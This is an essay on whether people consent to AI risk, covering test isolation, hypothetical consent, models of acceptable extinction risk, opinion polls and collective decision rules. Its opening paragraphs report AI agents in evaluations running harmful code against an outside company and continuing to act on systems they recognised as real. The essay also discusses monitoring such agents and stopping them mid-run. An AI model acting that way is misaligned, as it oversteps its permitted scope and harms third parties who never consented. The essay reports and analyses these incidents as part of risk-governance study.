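Asking likely targets for consent would not have protected everyone. The security company that ran the harmful code was not a target, and Anthropic's model had no information about the company. Strict isolation is the better solution for tests like that one, because an agent that cannot reach outsiders poses no risk to them that requires their consent.

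The testers' later changes suggest that stricter isolation was feasible. After the attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from the environments where its agents ran, and accepted that its new controls would slow research. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Slower research is a drawback, particularly if it delays the discovery of a dangerous ability. But the organisation that chose to run the test bears that burden, and a developer can limit the danger from delay by postponing the model's release until the test is finished.

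Isolation would defeat the purpose of an agent like the one in Australia, which had to search the live web. The tester would instead have to make sure the agent stopped when a site refused access. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented its incidents. But instructions may not be enough, because in all four runs against one company, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model recognised that the system was real and carried on. A person or a separate program therefore has to watch such an agent while it works and be able to stop it.

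## Frontier AI and hypothetical consent: would everyone have reason to accept the risk?

OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face before running tests that put it at risk, but no company can negotiate with each of eight billion people. A developer might argue that it doesn't need to ask, because everyone would accept the risk if they thought about it properly. This argument appeals to hypothetical consent, as a doctor does when she treats an unconscious accident victim. Philosophers disagree about how much authority hypothetical consent has. Others have tried to calculate what risk of extinction people would have reason to accept.

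### An agreement that nobody made

In the hypothetical consent argument, a risk wrongs someone only if she has good reason to object to it. She has no such reason if the benefits to her outweigh the danger, because a rational, well-informed person would then accept the risk. A risk that everyone exposed to it would rationally accept therefore wrongs nobody.

"Would accept" can be a prediction of what a real person would say if asked, and real people sometimes refuse good offers. It can also describe what an ideally rational version of her would say, which depends on what the person making the argument counts as rational. Developers would find the second meaning more convenient, because a real person's refusal would not prove them wrong.

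The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic objection to hypothetical consent in 1973, in a criticism of John Rawls. Rawls had defended his principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that an imagined contract is not a contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

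Dworkin did see a use for hypothetical agreements. If poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, one of them may argue for a new deal by saying that everyone would have agreed to it beforehand. That agreement doesn't bind anyone, because nobody made it. The player is arguing that a new deal is fair, and could do so without mentioning an agreement. By this reasoning, a developer who appeals to hypothetical consent still has to show that the risk is fair.

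In 2017 the philosopher David Enoch defended a larger role for hypothetical consent. He distinguished two things that people value and call autonomy. One is sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs and requires an actual decision. The other is non-alienation, which is living in keeping with one's deepest commitments. Suppose two unconscious patients need blood, and one is a devout Jehovah's Witness who never wrote down a refusal. Neither has said anything to the doctor, but what each would say gives the doctor a reason to treat them differently. On Enoch's account, hypothetical consent can matter in this way without giving either patient the final say.

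### Two vaccines

Contractualism, founded by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is the most developed theory of what each person could accept. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so their objections cannot be added together. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so killing him is wrong.

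When an act is risky, it matters whether people object to their chances or to the results. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends ex ante contractualism, which considers each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a one in 1,000 chance of dying, so about 1,000 children would die. Frick would still permit the second vaccine, because every parent could reasonably prefer it for her own child.

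According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally held a different view, ex post contractualism, which compares the results that we can foresee for individuals. The second vaccine will almost certainly kill a child, and that child's complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who she is. Death is worse than a limp, so the government must choose the first vaccine. The same reasoning seems to forbid air travel, because debris from a plane will eventually injure someone on the ground. Critics such as Elizabeth Ashford consider this far too strict.

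On Frick's view, a policy can improve everyone's odds and still be impermissible. A government may not choose 1,000 children by lottery and kill them in experiments to develop a perfect vaccine, even though each child would again start with a 999 in 1,000 chance of survival. After the draw, the chosen children would face certain death and could object before anyone harmed them.

Ex ante contractualism also permits some risks that the risk-bearer has no selfish reason to accept. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He and ten million others in his position each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from debris. The theory permits air travel because this risk is a smaller burden than a passenger would bear if nobody could fly. Hansson's test would also require some advantage to Jeb.

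About ten of these people will be hurt, and Jeb loses an arm. Endörfer objects that if Jeb's complaint counts for a millionth of its full weight, so does his claim to compensation. If full compensation for an arm is $1 million, Jeb is owed $1. An ex ante contractualist could answer that people under flight paths would want insurance beforehand, and that it would cost the airlines only about $1 per person. But the airlines could then send everybody a dollar or two in advance and give the ten injured people nothing more. Endörfer thinks ex post contractualism better explains why Jeb should receive full compensation and is less restrictive than its critics suppose.

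### When everyone dies together

Suppose the second vaccine has a one in 1,000 chance of failing completely, in which case all the children die. Each child's prospects are the same as before, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000. Ex ante contractualism therefore seems to permit this vaccine too, even though the possible outcomes are very different. Probably no child would die, but a whole generation could, whereas with separate risks about 999,000 of the million children would almost certainly survive.

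Ex post contractualism may be more lenient about the shared risk than about scattered deaths. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and allows that people may discount less likely harms. With the shared risk, there is a 99.9 percent chance that no child dies. An ex post contractualist might therefore have to forbid a vaccine that kills a thousand scattered children while allowing one that might kill everybody. A 1 percent risk of extinction from AI would also be unforeseeable in this sense.

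Another problem is that the ban on adding up objections, which protects Bob from the crowd, also stops the crowd from combining its objections to a risk everyone shares. Imagine an AI system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of giving a dying patient 40 more years. A young woman with 60 years left loses 0.6 years of life expectancy if the developer releases it, while the patient loses four if the developer does not. His complaint is stronger, and the losses of the other eight billion people cannot be added together to outweigh it.

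In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) considers a similar conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He thinks ex ante contractualism handles many such cases well but may not supply a complete ethics of risk.

A contractualist could reply that the young woman has more to lose than her own remaining years. If humanity went extinct, her children would die too, and nobody would be left to continue her work or remember her. These reasons are personal, so they strengthen each individual's objection without combining the losses of different people. How much they strengthen it depends on what each person cares about.

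### How much risk is extra income worth?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI system that makes people richer but might kill them all. In a simple version of his model, AI raises income by *g* = 10 percent a year and carries a *δ* = 1 percent chance of extinction each year. A planner chooses the number of years *T* to use it before switching it off for good. Both the growth and the danger then stop. If income starts at 1, it reaches *c* = e^(*gT*), and the planner maximises

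e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

The first term is the chance of survival, and *u*(*c*) is the well-being that a survivor gets from income *c*. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the added income is worth more than the added risk to everything people already have. The planner should stop when

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* ÷ *δ* = 10

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Jones starts it at about 6, based on the value of a statistical life.

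Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, with *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The left side then reaches 10 after 40 years. By then income has grown 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. American income per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

The result changes sharply if the value of extra income falls faster. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*, which is 1 for the logarithm. When *γ* is 2, well-being in this model is 7 − 1/*c*, so it starts at 6 and can never reach 7 however rich people become. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts measured values of *γ* at around 1.5. With the other assumptions unchanged, the calculation gives these results:

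| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of AI use | Growth in income | Total extinction risk accepted | Highest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3-fold | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% | 8% |

The size of the risk matters just as much. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, *g* ÷ *δ* would be 5. A year of life is already worth 6 years of income, so the planner would never switch the AI on, even with *γ* at 1.

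Jones does not claim to have found the right answer, because nobody can measure the inputs precisely. The model also omits growth from other sources, which would make AI less valuable. In a follow-up, Houlden (2024) adds such growth, along with safety research during a pause.

Another weakness of the model as a guide to hypothetical consent is that it gives everyone the same income and attitude to risk, so a single planner can choose for them all. In reality, someone with a *γ* of 1 would want to continue for decades after someone with a *γ* of 3 wanted to stop. A person who expected none of the new income would have no reason to start.

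### How much risk is a longer life worth?

AI might also make people live longer, and a longer life is easier to compare with a risk of death than money is. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what would be best for people alive today if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is dangerous too.

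His first model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works, their yearly risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

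In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is 9.4 years from now, when the risk is still about 19 percent. After that, the added safety from waiting no longer makes up for the chance of dying first. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, or in which each added year of life is worth less than the one before. One of these gives a wait of 8.4 years, although it also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. He concludes that developers should often move quickly until they can build the system, then pause briefly before releasing it.

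The estimates depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure and on the assumption that a longer life is worth gambling for. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström predicts that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom also has no direct evidence that most people would accept the risk.

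Jan Kulveit, commenting on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complained that it reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, when many people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not necessarily endorse considering only existing people, but thinks it useful to work out what follows from doing so. The paper discusses concern for relatives, but Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out because the young also want their parents to live. He leaves future generations for later work.

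In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that killing a random 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years would then give each person the same prospects as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Few people would call the killing acceptable, and Frick's ban on lethal lotteries would forbid it. But the killing would leave survivors, so anyone who cares whether humanity continues has a reason to think the extinction gamble is even worse. Bostrom answers that the first model only compares life expectancies and is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable.

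Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom told his online critics that the patient in the surgery example would presumably make the final decision, and that his analysis could inform the choice no matter who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a developer who used the result as a reason not to ask people would be like a surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without permission because the odds were good.

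### The Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is the 2 percent that Häggström cites, and he would accept that risk because he hopes AI might save humanity from other threats.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with the risk from other threats. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the model, waiting is better as long as safety research removes more risk in a year than other threats add. Suppose other threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, while the risk from AI starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth annually. Waiting the first year removes 0.2 percentage points of AI risk and adds about 0.1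 points of other risk. The best time to launch comes about seven years later, when the AI risk is around 1 percent. A person could therefore prefer a 2 percent risk to never having AI and still object to taking that risk now.

Häggström objects that a developer might apply the 2 percent to each new model, and 35 independent risks of that size would more likely than not end in catastrophe. For the total risk over 35 releases to stay at 2 percent, each release could carry only about 0.058 percent, or one in 1,700. Companies would have to share the 2 percent total, since a release by Google uses up some of the risk that people were willing to accept from OpenAI.

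The risks may not be independent. If successive models shared one possible flaw, and the first model proved harmless, the next would probably be harmless too. In the extreme case, all 35 releases together would carry a 2 percent risk. But a more capable model may be able to do damage that its predecessors could not, so their safety record is limited evidence that it is safe. The benefits also differ between releases, and someone who would accept a 2 percent risk for a cure for cancer need not accept another 2 percent for a slightly better chatbot.

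### The old, the young and the doubtful

Even people who agreed about the danger could differ in how much reason they had to accept it. Suppose a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's first calculation, someone with five years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 80 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit would be 25 percent. If AI added only two years, the limits would fall to 29 percent and 3 percent. For anyone who thought it would add nothing, the limit would be zero.

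Bostrom accepts that interests conflict in this way. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that policies that prioritize the worst off should therefore move faster. This resembles Shrader-Frechette's consent dilemma, because acceptance is easiest to claim from people whose present lives are hard. A poor woman may have reason to gamble on superintelligence only because nobody has given her medicines that already exist. Her hypothetical consent then depends partly on an injustice that others could end without exposing anyone to the new risk.

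People also misjudge what others would accept. Bostrom cites Tsevat and colleagues' 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. If someone close to a patient can get this wrong, an AI company should be even less confident about the wishes of strangers.

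### Whose attitude to risk?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can agree on every probability and on how good each outcome would be, and still disagree about whether a gamble is worthwhile. A cautious person may give more weight to the worse outcomes. In Buchak's theory, a chance *p* of getting something better counts as *r*(*p*), where *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. For example, if *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain's value.

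Consider a man who expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence. A launch has probability *x* of killing everyone. If it doesn't, there is a 1 percent chance that he lives 1,400 years and a 99 percent chance that he lives the same 40. His chance of at least 40 years is 1 − *x*, and his chance of the extra 1,360 is 0.01 × (1 − *x*). He should accept the launch if

40 × *r*(1 − *x*) + 1,360 × *r*(0.01 × (1 − *x*)) > 40

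If he maximises life expectancy, so that *r*(*p*) = *p*, he should accept any risk below about 25 percent. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the limit is about 0.17 percent. No discovery about AI would remove this roughly 150-fold difference, since both cases assume the same facts.

In 2017 Buchak proposed that when we choose on someone else's behalf, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. This seems right for a friend who looks after your savings while nobody can reach you. She should leave the money somewhere safe unless she knows you like to gamble.

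An AI developer knows the attitudes to risk of very few of the people it exposes, so under the rule it would have to assume that the rest are cautious. Even if it knew everyone's attitude, it could not give each person a different risk of extinction, so it would have to follow some people's attitudes and disregard others'. Choosing the most cautious reasonable attitude would almost give cautious people a veto, although it would exclude anyone too fearful ever to cross a road.

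Even a cautious person may prefer the gamble if her alternative is bad enough. Suppose a woman has six months to live, and a successful launch would give her an even chance of living another 40 years. If she cared only about her own survival, then with *r*(*p*) = *p*² she could still accept a risk of up to 78 percent. She would have a good reason to accept, but a healthy 20-year-old would also have a good reason to refuse the same risk, and a calculation based on one person's interests doesn't show that the other would agree.

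### What hypothetical consent can justify

Hypothetical consent is most useful when someone must make a decision that affects a person who cannot give or refuse consent. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and most of them are too young to judge the risks of AI. Adults therefore have to consider what would be in these children's interests, and children have more years of life to lose than almost anyone else.

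Hypothetical consent can also help explain why people may take very small risks for widely shared benefits without asking everyone. If a new model had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and clearly improved each person's prospects, a refusal would be hard to defend as reasonable. But a healthy young person who doubts that AI will greatly extend her life has good reason to refuse a 1 or 2 percent risk of extinction, so a developer cannot claim that everyone would accept it.

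Developers can use calculations like those of Jones and Bostrom to try to persuade people, but the results do not entitle developers to go ahead. Unlike the accident victim, most people at risk from AI are conscious, so governments can ask them before the decision.

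## The 2025 call for public buy-in: collective consent to superintelligence

Governments could ask the public before developers take risks with AI, but no country has yet held a national vote on whether to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that later drafted the model liability bill, called for a ban on building superintelligence until the public supports it. Surveys suggest that most Americans do not currently support building it, though the results depend heavily on the options pollsters offer.

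### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be built "safely and controllably". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all", a threshold that AI could cross much sooner.

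The ban would apply to development as well as release. This matters because internal tests can endanger outsiders too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October and named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the supporters. Five Nobel laureates, several evangelical leaders and Barack Obama's former national security adviser also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures. That is about one person in 60,000 worldwide, and the signatories all volunteered, so the total is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

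The statement does not specify how strong the buy-in must be, who would measure it or whose support counts. Buy-in is also weaker than consent. Someone can come to like a plan that nobody asked her to approve, perhaps because a company advertised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls hearing people there say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Buy-in could take the place of consent only if people understood the risk and could refuse it.

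### Objections to the wording

Kokotajlo's recollection comes from *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a collection of responses by the blogger thezvi. The main critic there is Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy at the White House. Ball argued that a ban would work only if some global organisation enforced it with essentially unchecked power, which the signatories would not like either. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* described the proposed ban as futile and potentially dangerous.

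Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Another supporter pointed out that governments already ban, without creating a central world power, technologies they consider unsafe.

Tegmark is right that people can object to a risk without first designing the institution that would prevent it. But the statement also sets conditions for ending the ban, and the ban will last indefinitely if nobody can tell whether they have been met. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have, if strong buy-in means almost nobody objects. Supporters can answer that few earlier inventions threatened to kill everyone, but they still need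 a standard that a safe system could meet.

### Häggström on democratic consent

Häggström had reached a similar conclusion in August 2025. He accepts that individual informed consent does not suit projects that affect all of society, but he still objects to companies going ahead without asking the public. Even if their plans succeed and nobody dies, he expects AI to cause havoc throughout the labour market and transform every other part of society, so proceeding without clear democratic consent seems to him "an injustice against all of us". Such consent would require well-informed elections on AI risk, which he calls for and which had not taken place when he wrote.

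This argument does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk, so it should interest people who think that risk is exaggerated. However, electricity and the internet also transformed society, and no electorate approved them in advance. Häggström needs to explain why AI is different. One possible reason is that a few companies have announced their aim before achieving it, which gives governments time to ask the public. A stronger reason is that people could correct most mistakes with electricity afterward, which may not be possible with superintelligence.

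Elections are also an imprecise way to obtain consent. Voters who oppose superintelligence may still choose a candidate who favours it if they agree with that candidate about taxes and health care. A referendum would separate the issues, but a national one would exclude people in other countries who are also exposed to the risk.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters promised enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought such AI could arrive within months or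 even weeks of AI that matched human experts.

After reading this, 64 percent said companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait until someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16 percent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The firm classed a further 16 percent as ambiguous.

The 64 percent includes 30 percent who chose "never", so only 34 percent made their opposition depend on safety. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and all of that 34 percent then accepted it, they and those already in favour would make up 50 percent of the public. Support would reach 66 percent only if everyone in the ambiguous group joined them. Strong buy-in might therefore require some people who chose "never" to change their minds.

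Tegmark summed up the poll by saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark's figure covers everyone else, including people who were undecided or content to leave the matter to ordinary business.

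The institute also reports that 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause. Respondents judged each approach separately and could support several at once, so the results show which approaches they would tolerate but not which they would choose. Regulation like that for ordinary software was also among the three most popular approaches, though it would be much looser than a pause.

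Among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of those who scored badly. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but the test also gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people already worried about those abilities were more likely to score well. People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were unusually willing to support unrestricted development.

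### The effect of the alternative

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, is a better test of what people would choose. The institute, which advocates policies against extreme AI risks, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to prevent their models from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Under a ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. With no regulation, users alone would be responsible for illegal activity.

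| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Voters prefer a ban to no regulation by more than three to one, but they prefer standards to a ban by a similar margin. These results are consistent if most people rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully claim public support, depending on which alternative they compare it with.

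In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is close to the policy in the Statement on Superintelligence, yet only 21 percent preferred a ban to mandatory standards. The gap may arise partly because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. Respondents may also see an important difference between stopping at today's level and stopping before AI surpasses people. A ballot would have to specify which of the two people were voting on.

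Smaller changes in wording matter too. After a Future of Life Institute letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, depending on how it asked. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated support at 51 percent. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one YouGov version said more than 1,000 had, and it also explained why other leaders disagreed.

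Support for some human control is much less sensitive to wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight in eight ways and found 59 to 78 percent in favour each time. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, found that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026), which does not campaign on AI, asked who should read a medical scan. Even assuming the AI was more accurate, 81 percent wanted both AI and a human to read it, and 3 percent wanted AI alone.

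The June survey also bears on Bostrom's suggestion that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence because they have less life to lose. Among voters aged 65 or over, 73 percent were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. The question was about AI in general, not about gambling on a longer life. Even so, a developer who claimed hypothetical consent from older people would be claiming it from the most worried age group.

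There is less evidence from other countries on superintelligence. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The largest recent international survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70 percent thought AI needed regulation, but the researchers did not ask what risk of extinction people would accept.

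### Giving people time to deliberate

Survey respondents may form an opinion in the few seconds it takes to answer, whereas a citizens' assembly gives people chosen by lot time to question experts and argue with one another. Belgium held one in 2024, in which 60 residents met over three weekends to make recommendations on European AI policy.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has tried to involve many more people online. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own. Roughly half of the resulting list overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its model Claude, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on the public's list and found it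 less biased than one trained on Anthropic's list, and about as capable.

This gave outsiders some influence over how a model behaved, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful ones. The project's Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, reach about 1,000 people at a time in dozens of countries. Participants include people whom American elections don't represent, but developers don't have to follow what they say.

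### Decisions that governments and voters have made

A collective decision must come from a body with the authority to accept or refuse the risk, so a record of opinion is not enough. The table lists four decisions that someone might cite as collective consent to advanced AI.

| Decision | Who took part | Exposed people without a voice | What it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Governments and elected representatives of 27 countries | About 94 percent of the world's population | Duties for AI companies operating in Europe |
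| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies | People outside the United States; Americans had a voice only through the president | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Two governments | Nearly four-fifths of humanity, and Chinese citizens who cannot vote their government out | Further talks and a channel for AI incidents |
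| Local votes on data centres, 3 November 2026 | Voters in the American towns and counties concerned | Everyone else | Whether and how companies could build nearby |

Legislation has the best claim of the four, because it binds companies that disagree and voters can replace the people who passed it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden object in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the EU law does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. The law does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. But neither it nor the draft Great American AI Act addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence. Only 16 percent of voters in the June survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI, as the American draft would partly do for three years.

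Druzin and his co-authors argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delaying action against irreversible harm. If they are right, a farmer in Bangladesh has a claim against reckless AI development even though she cannot vote in the country that permits it. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of this principle, so the claim might not succeed.

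The White House accord falls well short of consent by the people at risk. The companies that create the risk signed it, but most of the people who bear the risk had no representative who could have refused. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient. The dialogue with China is a plausible place to negotiate limits because it includes the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. So far the two governments have only agreed to talk, and neither has asked its public to approve the risk.

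The American elections of November 2026 came closer to what Häggström wanted. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (KJZZ, 2026) mentions data centres and AI among the subjects of 146 statewide measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones.

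These votes had real force, but they were mostly about where companies could build data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. A town that bans a data centre does not stop a company from training the same model elsewhere, and a resident might vote for the ban while wanting AI research to continue.

The votes may also have expressed a wider dislike of unregulated AI. In June the AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no rules for its AI systems. When the alternative came with safety requirements, support for the ban fell to 38 percent and 47 percent preferred the data centre. A vote on a ban alone cannot show how many supporters oppose all AI development and how many would accept it with stricter rules.

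### The case against waiting for consent

Requiring consent before change favours the status quo, which nobody consented to either. People did not agree to cancer or old age. At the current rate, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. Superintelligence would not save them all, and might save none, but a patient who dies a month before a cure arrives has lost something because other people wanted to wait.

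The Statement on Superintelligence answers part of this objection because it would not restrict other AI. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wants companies to develop tools that cure diseases rapidly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Allowing other AI meets the objection for cures that narrower tools can find. If some diseases can be cured only with superintelligence, the ban imposes a loss on the people who have them, and they should have a prominent part in any decision to continue it.

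Ball has a more general reason for not acting in advance. He told Wiblin in a podcast interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the people should have an impulse first and the government should then respond. Reacting works tolerably well for risks that leave people able to correct mistakes, and it avoids rules against dangers that never appear, but nobody would be left to react to extinction. The surveys also suggest that the public already has the impulse Ball describes, at least towards mandatory safety rules.

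The hardest objection concerns national borders. If every country had to agree, Iceland's 400,000 people could deny superintelligence to the rest of the world, but if one country's agreement were enough, its citizens could expose everyone else to the danger. Refusing to build superintelligence may also achieve little, because a country that refuses still faces the danger from one that builds it.

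A country that must wait for superintelligence loses less than one that others expose to a risk of extinction, because it keeps what it has and may still get the technology later. The exposed country could lose everything and has no guarantee of sharing the gains. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the statement, argues that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the country that wants to proceed. But this does not justify giving every government a permanent veto, because a small country could use one to extract money or protect an industry.

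### A workable minimum

Under a workable rule, voters would judge a specific plan to train a particular kind of system under stated safeguards, because they cannot sensibly accept or reject "superintelligence" in general. They would have to decide before training, as the 2026 break-ins show. The developer would have to let independent experts examine its evidence, and the experts would publish their estimates of the danger, including their disagreements.

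An assembly chosen by lot could then consider the plan. If organisers drew 1,000 members from around the world in proportion to population, about 40 would be American and 350 would come from China or India. Members could choose among options including the plan, stricter versions of it, more research first and refusal. Organisers could word the question differently for separate groups, and a majority that disappeared when the wording changed would not count as strong buy-in.

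The assembly could not bind anyone, so governments would have to make the final decision. The European Union has one model for preventing both a veto by a single country and domination by the largest countries. Many of its laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. At the United Nations, the same thresholds would require 107 countries with more than five billion people between them. Dictators would still vote on behalf of people who cannot remove them, which is a reason to publish the assembly's verdict beside each government's vote.

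Approval would cover only the system described and would expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years. A refusal would also expire, so that patients and others who stood to gain could ask again when the evidence improved. People who voted against an approved plan could not opt out of the danger, but they could have a guaranteed share of the benefits and a claim to compensation for harms, provided that someone survived to pay it.

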